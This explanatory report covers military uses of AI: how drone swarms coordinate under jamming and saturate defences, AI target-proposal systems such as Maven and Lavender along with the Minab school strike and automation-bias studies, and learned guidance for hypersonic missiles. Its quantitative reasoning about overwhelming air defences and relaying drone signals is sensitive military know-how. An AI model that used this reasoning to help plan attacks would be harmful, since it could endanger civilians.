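### Why drones talk mainly to their neighbours

If every pair of drones in a large swarm exchanged messages, the swarm would soon fill its radio channels. A swarm of *n* drones contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 25 drones make 300 pairs and 100 make 4,950.

Even small groups of drones can overload their network by exchanging too much information. Ukrainian troops use swarm software from Swarmer, a company with Ukrainian roots, and an officer said their drones had this problem at one stage, according to *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025 republished by To Vima.

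Now suppose that 100 drones fly in ten rows of ten, and each exchanges messages only with the drones directly beside, ahead of and behind it. That leaves 180 links. Short links are also harder to jam, because a jammer has to drown out a transmitter that is close to the receiver. But messages take longer to cross the swarm. A message from one corner needs 18 transmissions to reach the opposite corner, so drones in those corners may be acting on different information.

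### Jammed links and lost drones

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated four robots that had to divide ten targets among themselves. In one test, the robots stood still and exchanged messages to agree on a plan. Using one auction method, they reached a lasting agreement in 98 of 100 trials with perfect links, but in only 9 of 100 when half of the messages were lost.

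Two other methods succeeded in all 100 trials even with half of the messages lost. In one, each robot calculates the whole plan itself and takes its own part, so it doesn't need to send bids. But the test favoured this method because all four robots started with the same correct information, which drones that have been flying through jamming for ten minutes would not have.

Lost messages mattered less once the robots were moving and could correct their plans. With 40% of messages lost, the longest route under the best method grew by only about 11%. The robots did sometimes go to targets that a teammate had already reached, on average between one and two times per mission for the three methods with the shortest routes. In an attack with exploding drones, each of those visits would use up a weapon.

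A short radio range causes a different problem, because it splits the swarm into groups that are out of contact. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, simulated rescue drones with a range of 250 metres and called these groups "information islands". Two islands may both send a drone to the same task and leave another undone. When they regain contact, drones can keep swapping tasks and waste the distance they have already flown. Liu and Zhang's method keeps each drone mostly in its own area and stops it from abandoning a task at the last moment. Their drones completed about 80% of tasks, roughly seven percentage points more than with two established methods under the same conditions, but they sent more messages and did some extra travel.

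The other drones in a swarm can't tell whether a silent drone has been destroyed or jammed. If they wait for it, its target may get away. If they auction its target again and the drone was only jammed, two drones hit the same target.

### Demonstrations

In a 2016 flight test, three American fighter jets released more than 100 small Perdix drones. The US Defense Department said the drones made decisions collectively, flew in adaptive formations and closed gaps in the group by themselves, which is coordination in the strict sense.

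Later demonstrations have often involved fewer drones. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a Swedish video from January 2025 in which ten quadcopters take off and send footage of snowy forests to operators on the ground. The drones are doing reconnaissance, and a video of them flying in formation is weak evidence of how they divide up work.

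In August 2026 Bloomberg described a test by the company Auterion on a farm in Maryland (retold in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Bloomberg*, 2026). An operator looked at a tank through the lead drone's camera, picked five spots on it and pressed one button. Five quadcopters then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and struck the side of the tank with chalk charges, one after another. They would have followed the tank if it had moved. Because the operator chose the target and the points of impact, these were AI-guided drones attacking as a group, not autonomous weapons.

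On 25 March 2026, China's state broadcaster showed a full demonstration of Atlas, a swarm system that launches drones from a ground vehicle. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, quotes a warning from CETC, a Chinese state electronics group, that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat. CETC said a swarm should be judged on abilities such as survival, awareness of its surroundings and decision-making.

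The newest case is SWARMR, which the Finnish company Patria and the AI company NestAI showed at a closed event on 2 December 2026. Singsit's *Patria demonstrates AI-enabled SWARMR drone system in Finland* (2026) also reported the event. One operator directs a mix of reconnaissance and strike drones and approves every attack, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Patria's SWARMR Is a Software Bet, Not an Airframe* (2026). The developers also say that the drones keep coordinating if the link to the ground drops. Without that link, the swarm can keep flying and searching, but nobody can approve a strike, so it has to hold fire or attack without approval.

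### Combat use

Israeli military officials told local media in 2021 that they had used a swarm of small drones to locate, identify and attack militants in Gaza. That would be the earliest use of a drone swarm in combat, but the officials gave little detail, and the Israeli military does not appear to have discussed swarms since. Some drone experts suspect that the technology had problems.

The evidence from Ukraine is better. Ukrainian forces began using Swarmer's software in about 2024, first to lay mines and later against Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The officer quoted by To Vima said his unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had flown as many as eight. Swarmer had tested the software with 25 drones.

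In a typical mission, a reconnaissance drone and two bomber drones attack a Russian trench. The operator gives them an area to search and the order to attack once they have spotted an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route, and the drones then decide among themselves which one drops its bombs and when. The mission takes three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator), and the officer said it would take nine without the software.

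Swarmer says that a person ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. The officer's description doesn't make clear whether that person chooses a particular trench or only an area to search. If the drones bomb whatever their software classifies as an enemy position in that area, the group is an autonomous weapon.

It is also unclear how common these attacks are. Analysts told The Wall Street Journal that they were the first known routine use of swarms in combat, but the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor notes that some specialist outlets describe only tests or isolated cases. In early 2026 Swarmer reported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. If each unit flew roughly a hundred a year, the rate the officer described, that total would have required more than 500 units. It therefore probably includes many missions in which the software assisted a single drone.

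Drones can be autonomous without coordinating as a swarm. The disputed "Terminator" trial of ten quadcopters reportedly killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut, but Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives no indication that the drones exchanged information. If the account is accurate, they were separate autonomous weapons.

### Mesh networks in Russian drones

Some Russian long-range drones exchange signals, but mainly so that a pilot can steer them. Their radios form a mesh network, in which each radio can pass on messages for the others. Russia turned to these radios after SpaceX, in February 2026, blocked the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces had been using without authorisation. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a chain that starts at ground stations near the front or along the borders of Russia and Belarus and continues from drone to drone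 into Ukraine. Video travels back the same way.

On 29 September 2026 Russia published footage of a strike on an office building in Kyiv. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, said one jet drone hit the building while a second circled nearly three kilometres above it, filming the attack and relaying the signal. A source in Ukraine's Defence Ministry said Russian crews now fly these weapons much like first-person-view (FPV) drones, so a person still selects the target.

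A mesh network is harder to break than a single chain of relays. If a signal has to pass through five relays in a row and each works 90% of the time, the signal gets through 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. With two relays at each stage, either of which can reach both relays at the next, a stage fails only 1% of the time and the signal gets through 0.99⁵ = 95% of the time. These figures assume that the relays fail independently, but a powerful jammer can silence both relays at a stage at once.

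The same radios could carry bids between drones. Militarnyi considers the radios a building block for more capable swarms but stresses that a networked salvo is not yet a swarm.

### Overwhelming the defence

An attacker can saturate a defence without coordinating its drones, by sending more than the defender can shoot at. If 50 drones meet 30 interceptors that each work 80% of the time, the defence stops 24 on average and 26 get through. Only six would get through if the attacker sent 30, but the 20 extra drones face no interceptors.

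This assumes that every interceptor goes after a different drone. If the crews pick targets at random, some will shoot at the same drone and about 31 will get through, so the defenders, too, need to divide up their targets. Russia also mixes cheap Gerbera decoys into its raids. If 20 of the 50 drones are decoys that the defenders can't recognise, about ten of the 24 they stop will be harmless.

The time defenders have to respond matters as much as the numbers involved. A defender who can fire once at each drone, check the results and fire again at the survivors needs about 60 interceptors to let only two of the 50 through. A defender without time to check must fire two interceptors at every drone, or 100 in total, to get the same result. Jet-powered drones leave less time, and Ukraine's prime minister warned that Russia could launch 6,500 of them in November 2026 (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia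 could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*), an average of more than 200 a day.

Coordination would let surviving drones take over the targets of those that are lost. Suppose an attacker assigns two of its 50 drones to each of 25 targets, and the defence stops 24 drones at random. If the drones follow fixed routes, about six targets escape because both drones assigned to them are lost, while other targets are hit twice. A swarm could in principle redirect its 26 surviving drones to cover all 25 targets, if they still had working links and enough fuel to change course.

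### Microwaves and lasers

A high-power microwave weapon disrupts or burns out electronics with a beam of radio energy. It can affect every drone in the beam at once, including those that ordinary jamming can't stop because they fly without a radio link. The American think tank CNAS (2025) calls it the technology "most capable of defeating swarms and high-volume attacks". But the beam weakens with distance, delivering a quarter of the power per square metre at twice the range, and metal shielding can protect a drone's circuits. The beam can also damage the defender's own drones if they are in its path.

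A laser burns through one drone at a time. Suppose it has a range of five kilometres and needs five seconds per drone. Drones flying straight at it at 500 kilometres per hour cover that distance in 36 seconds, so it can stop about seven, whether ten arrive or 50. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, lists a report that Ukraine's Blysk laser has shot down its first jet-powered Geran. This is a success against a fast target, but a single drone doesn't test how quickly the laser can switch between targets in a group.

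### Predicting what a swarm will do

Engineers can check each rule in a swarm's software and still not know how the group will behave, because every drone reacts to others that are reacting to it. If one drone mistakes a tractor for a tank and shares the detection, the error can spread to drones that never saw the tractor. The number of possible situations also grows exponentially with the size of the swarm. If each drone is either working or lost, ten drones have 1,024 possible combinations and 100 have about 10³⁰, not counting differences in weather, terrain or the order of the losses.

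Developers therefore run many simulations. Lott and Honary ran 112,500 in their main experiment and gave every method the same target layouts, so that differences in the results came from the methods. They also found that a method that works on a small task can fail on a larger one. When a quarter of messages were lost, one method was reliable with few targets but never produced a complete plan with 25 or 50. Even a perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 trials in a row.

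Simulations also leave things out. Lott and Honary's robots moved on a flat grid without obstacles, knew where the targets were, and were not under fire. The messages that prevented collisions always arrived, even when other links were bad. Flight tests can include real radios, wind and jamming, but they are too expensive to repeat thousands of times, and a public demonstration usually shows a single run.

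Developers also get data from combat. Dozens of Russian jet drones have recently attacked Ukraine in daylight, when they are less effective. Kryzhanivska cites analysts who think Russia is using these raids to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

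## How does AI propose targets, and do people check them?

Decision-support systems combine sensor data with intelligence records to pick out people, vehicles or buildings that fit a pattern. They propose these as targets, and people decide whether to attack. The protection that human approval gives civilians depends on how much time and information the reviewers have. Israeli intelligence officers have described checks of about 20 seconds, an account the Israeli military disputes. American commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before a strike that killed more than 150 people at an Iranian school.

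### From sensor data to a list of targets

The US military's main system is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that took image-recognition software to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google was the programme's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests about the work, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. NATO acquired a version of the system in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

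Suppose staff are looking for missile launchers. The system takes in satellite photographs, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports. Image-recognition software marks anything that looks like a launcher. Other software links related records. It might match a truck that a drone filmed at noon to one that a satellite photographed at two, or to an old report about the warehouse where the truck parks. A large language model such as Anthropic's Claude can scan and summarise the documents. The system then suggests targets and helps staff rank them and choose munitions, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Staff select targets on the screen and send them up the chain of command for approval.

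Using AI to propose targets saves a great deal of labour. With Maven, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed only 20 people to match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

### Where errors enter

Errors can occur at any of these steps. A record may be out of date. The image-recognition software may mistake a lorry for a launcher. Maven was about 60% accurate in older Pentagon data, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. The linking software may still link a phone to a militant who has given it to a cousin. If each of four steps is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time.

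Later steps often can't correct an earlier mistake because they use its result as input, and they can make it look more credible. If three databases copy the same old report, an analyst sees three matching records and may treat them as independent sources.

A correct detection can still lead to a wrong strike, because detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, a farm worker named Barakat, said he and two friends were on their way home from an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

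### Lavender and the Gospel

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, described an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, depending on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and had at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims, reports that the data also included some civil defence workers. Software that learns from such examples may give other civil defence workers high scores too.

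Another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings as targets. +972 had reported earlier that it generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". The Conversation also describes a third tool, Where's Daddy?, which reportedly alerted the military when someone on Lavender's list came home, often to their family, so one wrong name could lead to the deaths of a whole household.

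The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Even so, one said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about "20 seconds" on a target, mainly to make sure it was a man (reprinted in Longreads, 2024).

The 10% most naturally means that one in ten people on the list was not a militant, which would be 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. It can't mean that Lavender wrongly marked 10% of Gaza's civilians, because Gaza has about two million people and the list would then have had around 200,000 names. The 3,700 is also not a count of wrongful deaths, because some people on the list may never have come under attack, and strikes on others could kill relatives and neighbours who were not on it.

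The error rate can also vary widely within a list that averages 10%. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 people with the highest scores are on the list by mistake, and 13% of the other 27,000. That makes 200 errors in the first group and about 3,500 in the second, or about 10% overall. An army that lowers the score needed to get on the list adds people at the low-scoring end, where mistakes are more common.

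Checking whether a target is male would remove women from the list, but it would leave a male civil defence worker or a man with a militant's old phone. A better check takes time:

| Time per person | Staff hours for 37,000 people | Days for 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 206 | Less than 1 |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 | 26 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 154 |

If the officers' account is right, human approval was largely a formality, because the people approving targets had little chance of finding most of the errors.

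The Israeli military rejects this account. It said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and called its information systems "merely tools for analysts", according to The Washington Times (2024). In a separate response, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. The military's directives require analysts to examine each target independently, according to its full statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

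Despite the tone of the denial, both accounts describe software that brings together intelligence on suspected militants for people to use. They disagree about whether analysts then checked the result themselves or mostly accepted it. The officers claim to describe what happened in practice, whereas a directive is evidence of what analysts were supposed to do.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, the problem is more one of policy than of careless reviewers, because a commander who accepts a 10% error rate for 37,000 people has accepted thousands of errors before anyone reviews the names.

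*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, says outsiders can't fully test the claims unless Israel gives them access to the systems. It still concludes that Israel used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and found that they used faulty data and rough approximations. Longer checks would help with these problems only if the reviewers had better information than the software.

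### AI in the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

American officials have openly said that AI played a large part in the war on Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools". *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Also in March, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its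 funding.

But "supported" could mean that Maven found a target in new satellite pictures, or only that it displayed one that analysts had chosen ten years earlier. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. However, The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

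The second description is more plausible for many of the first day's targets. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites such as bases usually come from lists American analysts have compiled over decades. Software can quickly sort and rank such a list without having chosen the targets on it.

### The school in Minab

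On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed and at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other counts are higher, including the 182 deaths reported by Iranian state media. The mission found that two cruise missiles from an American airstrike hit the school. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, but as of June the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths.

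The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The building was inside the base's compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

Several news organisations, relying mostly on unnamed officials, report that the American target records were out of date. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, but the military missed the note and its systems did not share information properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. A former senior defence official said that once analysts have listed a building as a possible target, it could go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike (Reader Supported News, *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*). CNN's sources said senior commanders also bypassed database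 warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

AI's role in the error is less certain. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target lists. By October, people involved in the military's internal review had given Bloomberg a different account, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the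 site before the attack.

These accounts can all be true. People recorded the building as military, nobody corrected the record, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and people approved it. There is no public evidence that image-recognition software misidentified the school as a base, and Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, "human error" is an incomplete explanation, because the staff might have questioned the old record if it had not come as a Maven recommendation.

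David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but his assessment does not establish how carefully that person checked. Maven's records might show who opened the file, for how long, and whether a warning appeared on the screen. By late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis, argues that the failure to take precautions is apparent, which would hold whether or not AI was involved.

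### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). People can also reject good advice because it comes from software, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

People have died both when crews relied on automated systems and when they overrode them. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units involved were used to relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane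 down, killing 290 people.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment on the problem in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experiment also varied how competent the adviser was said to be. In a test like this, someone who gives up a correct answer because of an algorithm's wrong advice shows automation bias, and someone who keeps a wrong answer despite an algorithm's good advice may be showing aversion to algorithms.

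Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew AI best. A short introduction to a new system might therefore make military staff more confident without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Responses also depended on the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how the adviser was described.

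Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it.

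Other explanations are possible. The cadets took the test in May 2025, at least two years after the public did, and many people had become familiar with chatbots and their mistakes by then. The comparison group came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended one selective American academy. Only 45% of the cadets contacted completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit, so those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

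Conditions in both experiments were very different from those on the first day in Iran. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Horowitz and Kahn note that earlier research found more automation bias when people are short of time. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies.

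### Better checks or more strikes?

Software that takes over the searching and sorting could leave people more time to check each target, and it could also do some of the checking. Albergotti argues that a closer look at the satellite pictures, or simply an internet search, could have prevented the attack in Minab, and notes that Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings. An army could have software run such checks on every fixed target on its list before a war begins.

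Critics fear that armed forces will use the time they save to carry out more strikes. The number of wrong targets that people approve is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of proposals, *e* is the share that are wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. With invented figures:

| | Proposals | Share wrong | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
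| Staff without AI | 100 | 10% | 80% | 2 |
| AI, same number of proposals | 100 | 5% | 80% | 1 |
| AI, ten times as many, brief checks | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 40 |

In both rows with AI, the software makes half as many mistakes as the staff. It reduces the harm only if commanders keep the number of proposals down or add enough reviewers.

So far, commanders seem to have preferred more strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that operators get very little time to review them. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

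The staffing figures for Maven show how much less time people could have to check each target. If 2,000 people working 12-hour shifts handle 1,000 targets a day, they have 24 staff hours for each target. A team of 20 would have about 14 staff minutes. This is not an estimate of how long anyone spent on a target in Iran, because the larger team would spend much of its time on work that software now does, and many of Iran's fixed sites had been on American lists for years. But a team of 20 that spent one staff hour on each target could handle only 240 a day.

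The best attempt to measure the effect on civilians comes from Somalia. In the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017, Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes that killed at least 25 civilians. In the two years after, it recorded 153 that killed at least 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars. Civilian deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes.

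This doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet the "near certainty" standard. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. There were also so few deaths in the first period that one or two bad strikes could change the rate considerably. Still, the figures are evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians.

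Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He also said armed forces rarely get features that would help prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. After the attack in Minab, analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, a review of all the relevant intelligence. One US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Other sources said Central Command had restricted access to that investigation's interviews, which could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake.

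## What does AI do in hypersonic weapons?

Researchers are testing AI for hypersonic weapons mainly to predict airflow and heat and to steer the missile. Neither task involves choosing the target. In simulations, guidance software trained by trial and error has outperformed some conventional methods, but it is unclear whether any missile in service uses it. Analysts dispute whether the weapons are worth their cost. Better software would do little to settle that dispute, because heat and drag limit what the missiles can do.

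### Why hypersonic flight is hard to steer

Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, divide a glider's flight into six stages. A rocket accelerates the glider, which then coasts above the atmosphere, re-enters, pulls up, glides and finally dives at its target. Thrusters can correct the glider's course in space, but in denser air it has to steer with aerodynamic forces (*Flight Envelope Protection for a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Using Adaptive Safety-Critical Control*, 2026).

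Those forces are hard to predict. The missile's surface can reach 3,000°F (about 1,650°C) for long periods, according to the Congressional Budget Office's 2023 report *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*. The heat bends the body and control surfaces and wears away material. This changes the airflow, which changes both the forces and the heating.

An unpowered glider's range is roughly proportional to its lift-to-drag ratio, so if designers overestimate that ratio by 3%, a glider that makes no corrections will fall about 150 kilometres short on a 5,000-kilometre glide.

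The hot air around the vehicle can also turn into plasma, an electrically charged gas that can block radio signals, as happens to spacecraft returning to Earth. The missile may then lose satellite navigation and any messages from its operators, and have to rely on inertial navigation, with little time to correct its errors. An intercontinental glider may start its glide at about six kilometres per second, so it would travel about three kilometres during a half-second delay.

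### Faster estimates of air and heat

Engineers can calculate the airflow in detail with computational fluid dynamics, which divides the air around the vehicle into small cells and works out how each affects its neighbours. These calculations are slow. If each took ten hours and a flight passed through 1,000 combinations of speed, height and angle, simulating the flight would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year. Software that learns by trial and error needs thousands of simulated flights.

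A surrogate model is a fast approximation trained on a limited number of detailed calculations or test results. *Physics-Infused Reduced Order Modeling of Aerothermal Loads for Hypersonic Aerothermoelastic Analysis* (2022) uses one to estimate heating. *Sensitivity driven experimental design to facilitate control of dynamical systems* (2022) uses one trained on flight data from NASA's experimental X-43 to steer a simulated glider.

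This is probably the least controversial use of AI in these weapons, since engineers can check the surrogate against a slower calculation before any flight. But a surrogate is reliable only near the conditions it was trained on. In the X-43 example, nobody knows the real aerodynamic values exactly, so the researchers tested their method against "true" aerodynamics they had made by altering the surrogate. Such a test can show that a controller tolerates the kinds of errors its designers anticipated.

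### Planning the path

Traditionally, planners calculate the best path before launch and the missile follows it. That path is best only if the air and the vehicle match the planners' assumptions. If the missile meets more drag than expected, it may overheat trying to return to the planned path, or be unable to return at all.

Another approach is to recalculate the path during flight. *Method for Constrained Computational Guidance and Control with Application to Hypersonic Entry* (2026) describes a recent example, also tested in simulation. The method repeatedly solves an optimisation problem and does not need machine learning, so a missile that changes its route in flight is not necessarily using AI.

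Planning can also include assigning missiles to targets. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) mentions earlier research in which a neural network made these assignments for a simulated hypersonic strike. The network came close to the best possible plan in a small fraction of the usual computing time. If people supply the list of targets, the software only decides which missile goes to each one, much like the auctions that divide tasks in a drone swarm.

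### Guidance learned by trial

In reinforcement learning, software steers a simulated vehicle, receives a score for the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. Researchers can vary the air, the vehicle and the sensors between flights and give the software a short-term memory. The software can then learn to infer the current conditions from the vehicle's recent motion and adjust to them.

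In *Adaptive Approach Phase Guidance for a Hypersonic Glider via Reinforcement Meta Learning* (2021), Gaudet, Drozd, Furfaro and colleagues tested learned guidance on a simulated 8,000-kilometre flight. They worked at the University of Arizona with money from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory. They compared the learned guidance with a conventional controller that followed a precalculated path, and ran 5,000 flights for each set of conditions. A flight succeeded if the glider came within one kilometre of its goal, both horizontally and in height.

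| Difference from the expected air and aerodynamics | Learned guidance | Conventional controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 3% | 100% | 39.5% |
| Up to 5% | 99.98% | 19.75% |

The researchers gave the conventional controller an easier test than the learned guidance. They left out the steering faults and the variations in starting height and speed, because these made the conventional controller's results much worse. The conventional controller also broke limits on heat, pressure or load in 8.9% of the flights in the second row, while the learned guidance broke none.

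I don't think the table shows that learning itself made the difference. The learned guidance could change its path, whereas the conventional controller had to return to a fixed one. When the team trained a second learned system to follow a fixed path, it did much worse than the first. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the freedom to change the path, which conventional methods that replan in flight also have. The researchers acknowledge that an earlier method of this kind coped much better than their benchmark and broke no limits.

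They reply that replanning may be too slow once a simulation includes the vehicle's rotation as well as its path, while a trained network needs only a few milliseconds. This is a reasonable argument for learned guidance, but they didn't test it in this paper. Their simulation treated the glider as a point with no rotation and used a scaled-down version of the space shuttle's aerodynamics.

The flights also ended before the final dive. Coming within a kilometre of the intended point is useful at that stage, but the same error would be a poor result for a conventional warhead hitting the ground.

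### A harder test, with an interceptor

Gaudet (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, used a much more detailed simulation, with rotation, imperfect sensors and limits on how fast the fins can move. The software controlled the fins of a defensive missile meant to hit a hypersonic weapon, but a conventional guidance law still determined how the missile should turn.

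Gaudet compared a standard autopilot, the same autopilot with a neural network adjusting its settings in flight, and a fully learned controller. To count as a hit, the interceptor had to pass within 25 centimetres of the target's position.

| Simulated conditions | Standard autopilot | Standard with learned adjustments | Fully learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal, target not evading | 100% | 100% | 100% |
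| Target evading, modest uncertainty | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Same, with the sensor's view ten times as distorted | 11% | 15% | 27% |

In the second row, a defender would need about 2.5 interceptors with the standard autopilot to match one with the learned controller, assuming misses are independent (1 − 0.3²·⁵ ≈ 95%).

The learned controller's advantage also depended on how the target moved. It hit a weaving target 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the standard autopilot, but the two were nearly equal against a target that turned steadily in one direction (99% and 98%). It outperformed the autopilot against two kinds of manoeuvre that were not in its training, which is better evidence than a high score on those it was trained on.

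But the simulation gave every controller the target's exact relative velocity, which a real interceptor would have to estimate. Gaudet notes that this estimate significantly affects performance and leaves it to a separate paper. As the third row shows, better control of the fins can't make up for a badly distorted view.

### What simulation cannot show

The learned glider guidance had no failures in 5,000 simulated flights, so its failure rate in that simulator is very probably below 0.1%. Its real failure rate could be far higher if the simulator leaves out something important, and another million simulated flights would not reveal the omission. Flight tests can reveal it, but they are expensive and destroy the vehicle.

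A conventional autopilot has an advantage over a learned one because engineers have standard mathematical checks for its stability. Gaudet points out that these checks simplify the aerodynamics, so they don't prove that the autopilot will be stable in real hypersonic flight. Both kinds of controller therefore need extensive simulation before a flight test. The version with learned adjustments hits its target less often than the fully learned version, but engineers can restrict its adjustments to settings that pass the usual checks.

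Most learned controllers for aircraft and missiles lose points when they break a safety limit, which discourages dangerous actions but does not rule them out. Rastgoftar's software removes such actions from the list of choices, along with actions that are safe now but would leave no safe choice later, such as a descent too steep to pull out of before the vehicle overheats. The safety guarantee holds only for the software's model, in which the vehicle is a point moving up, down and forward.

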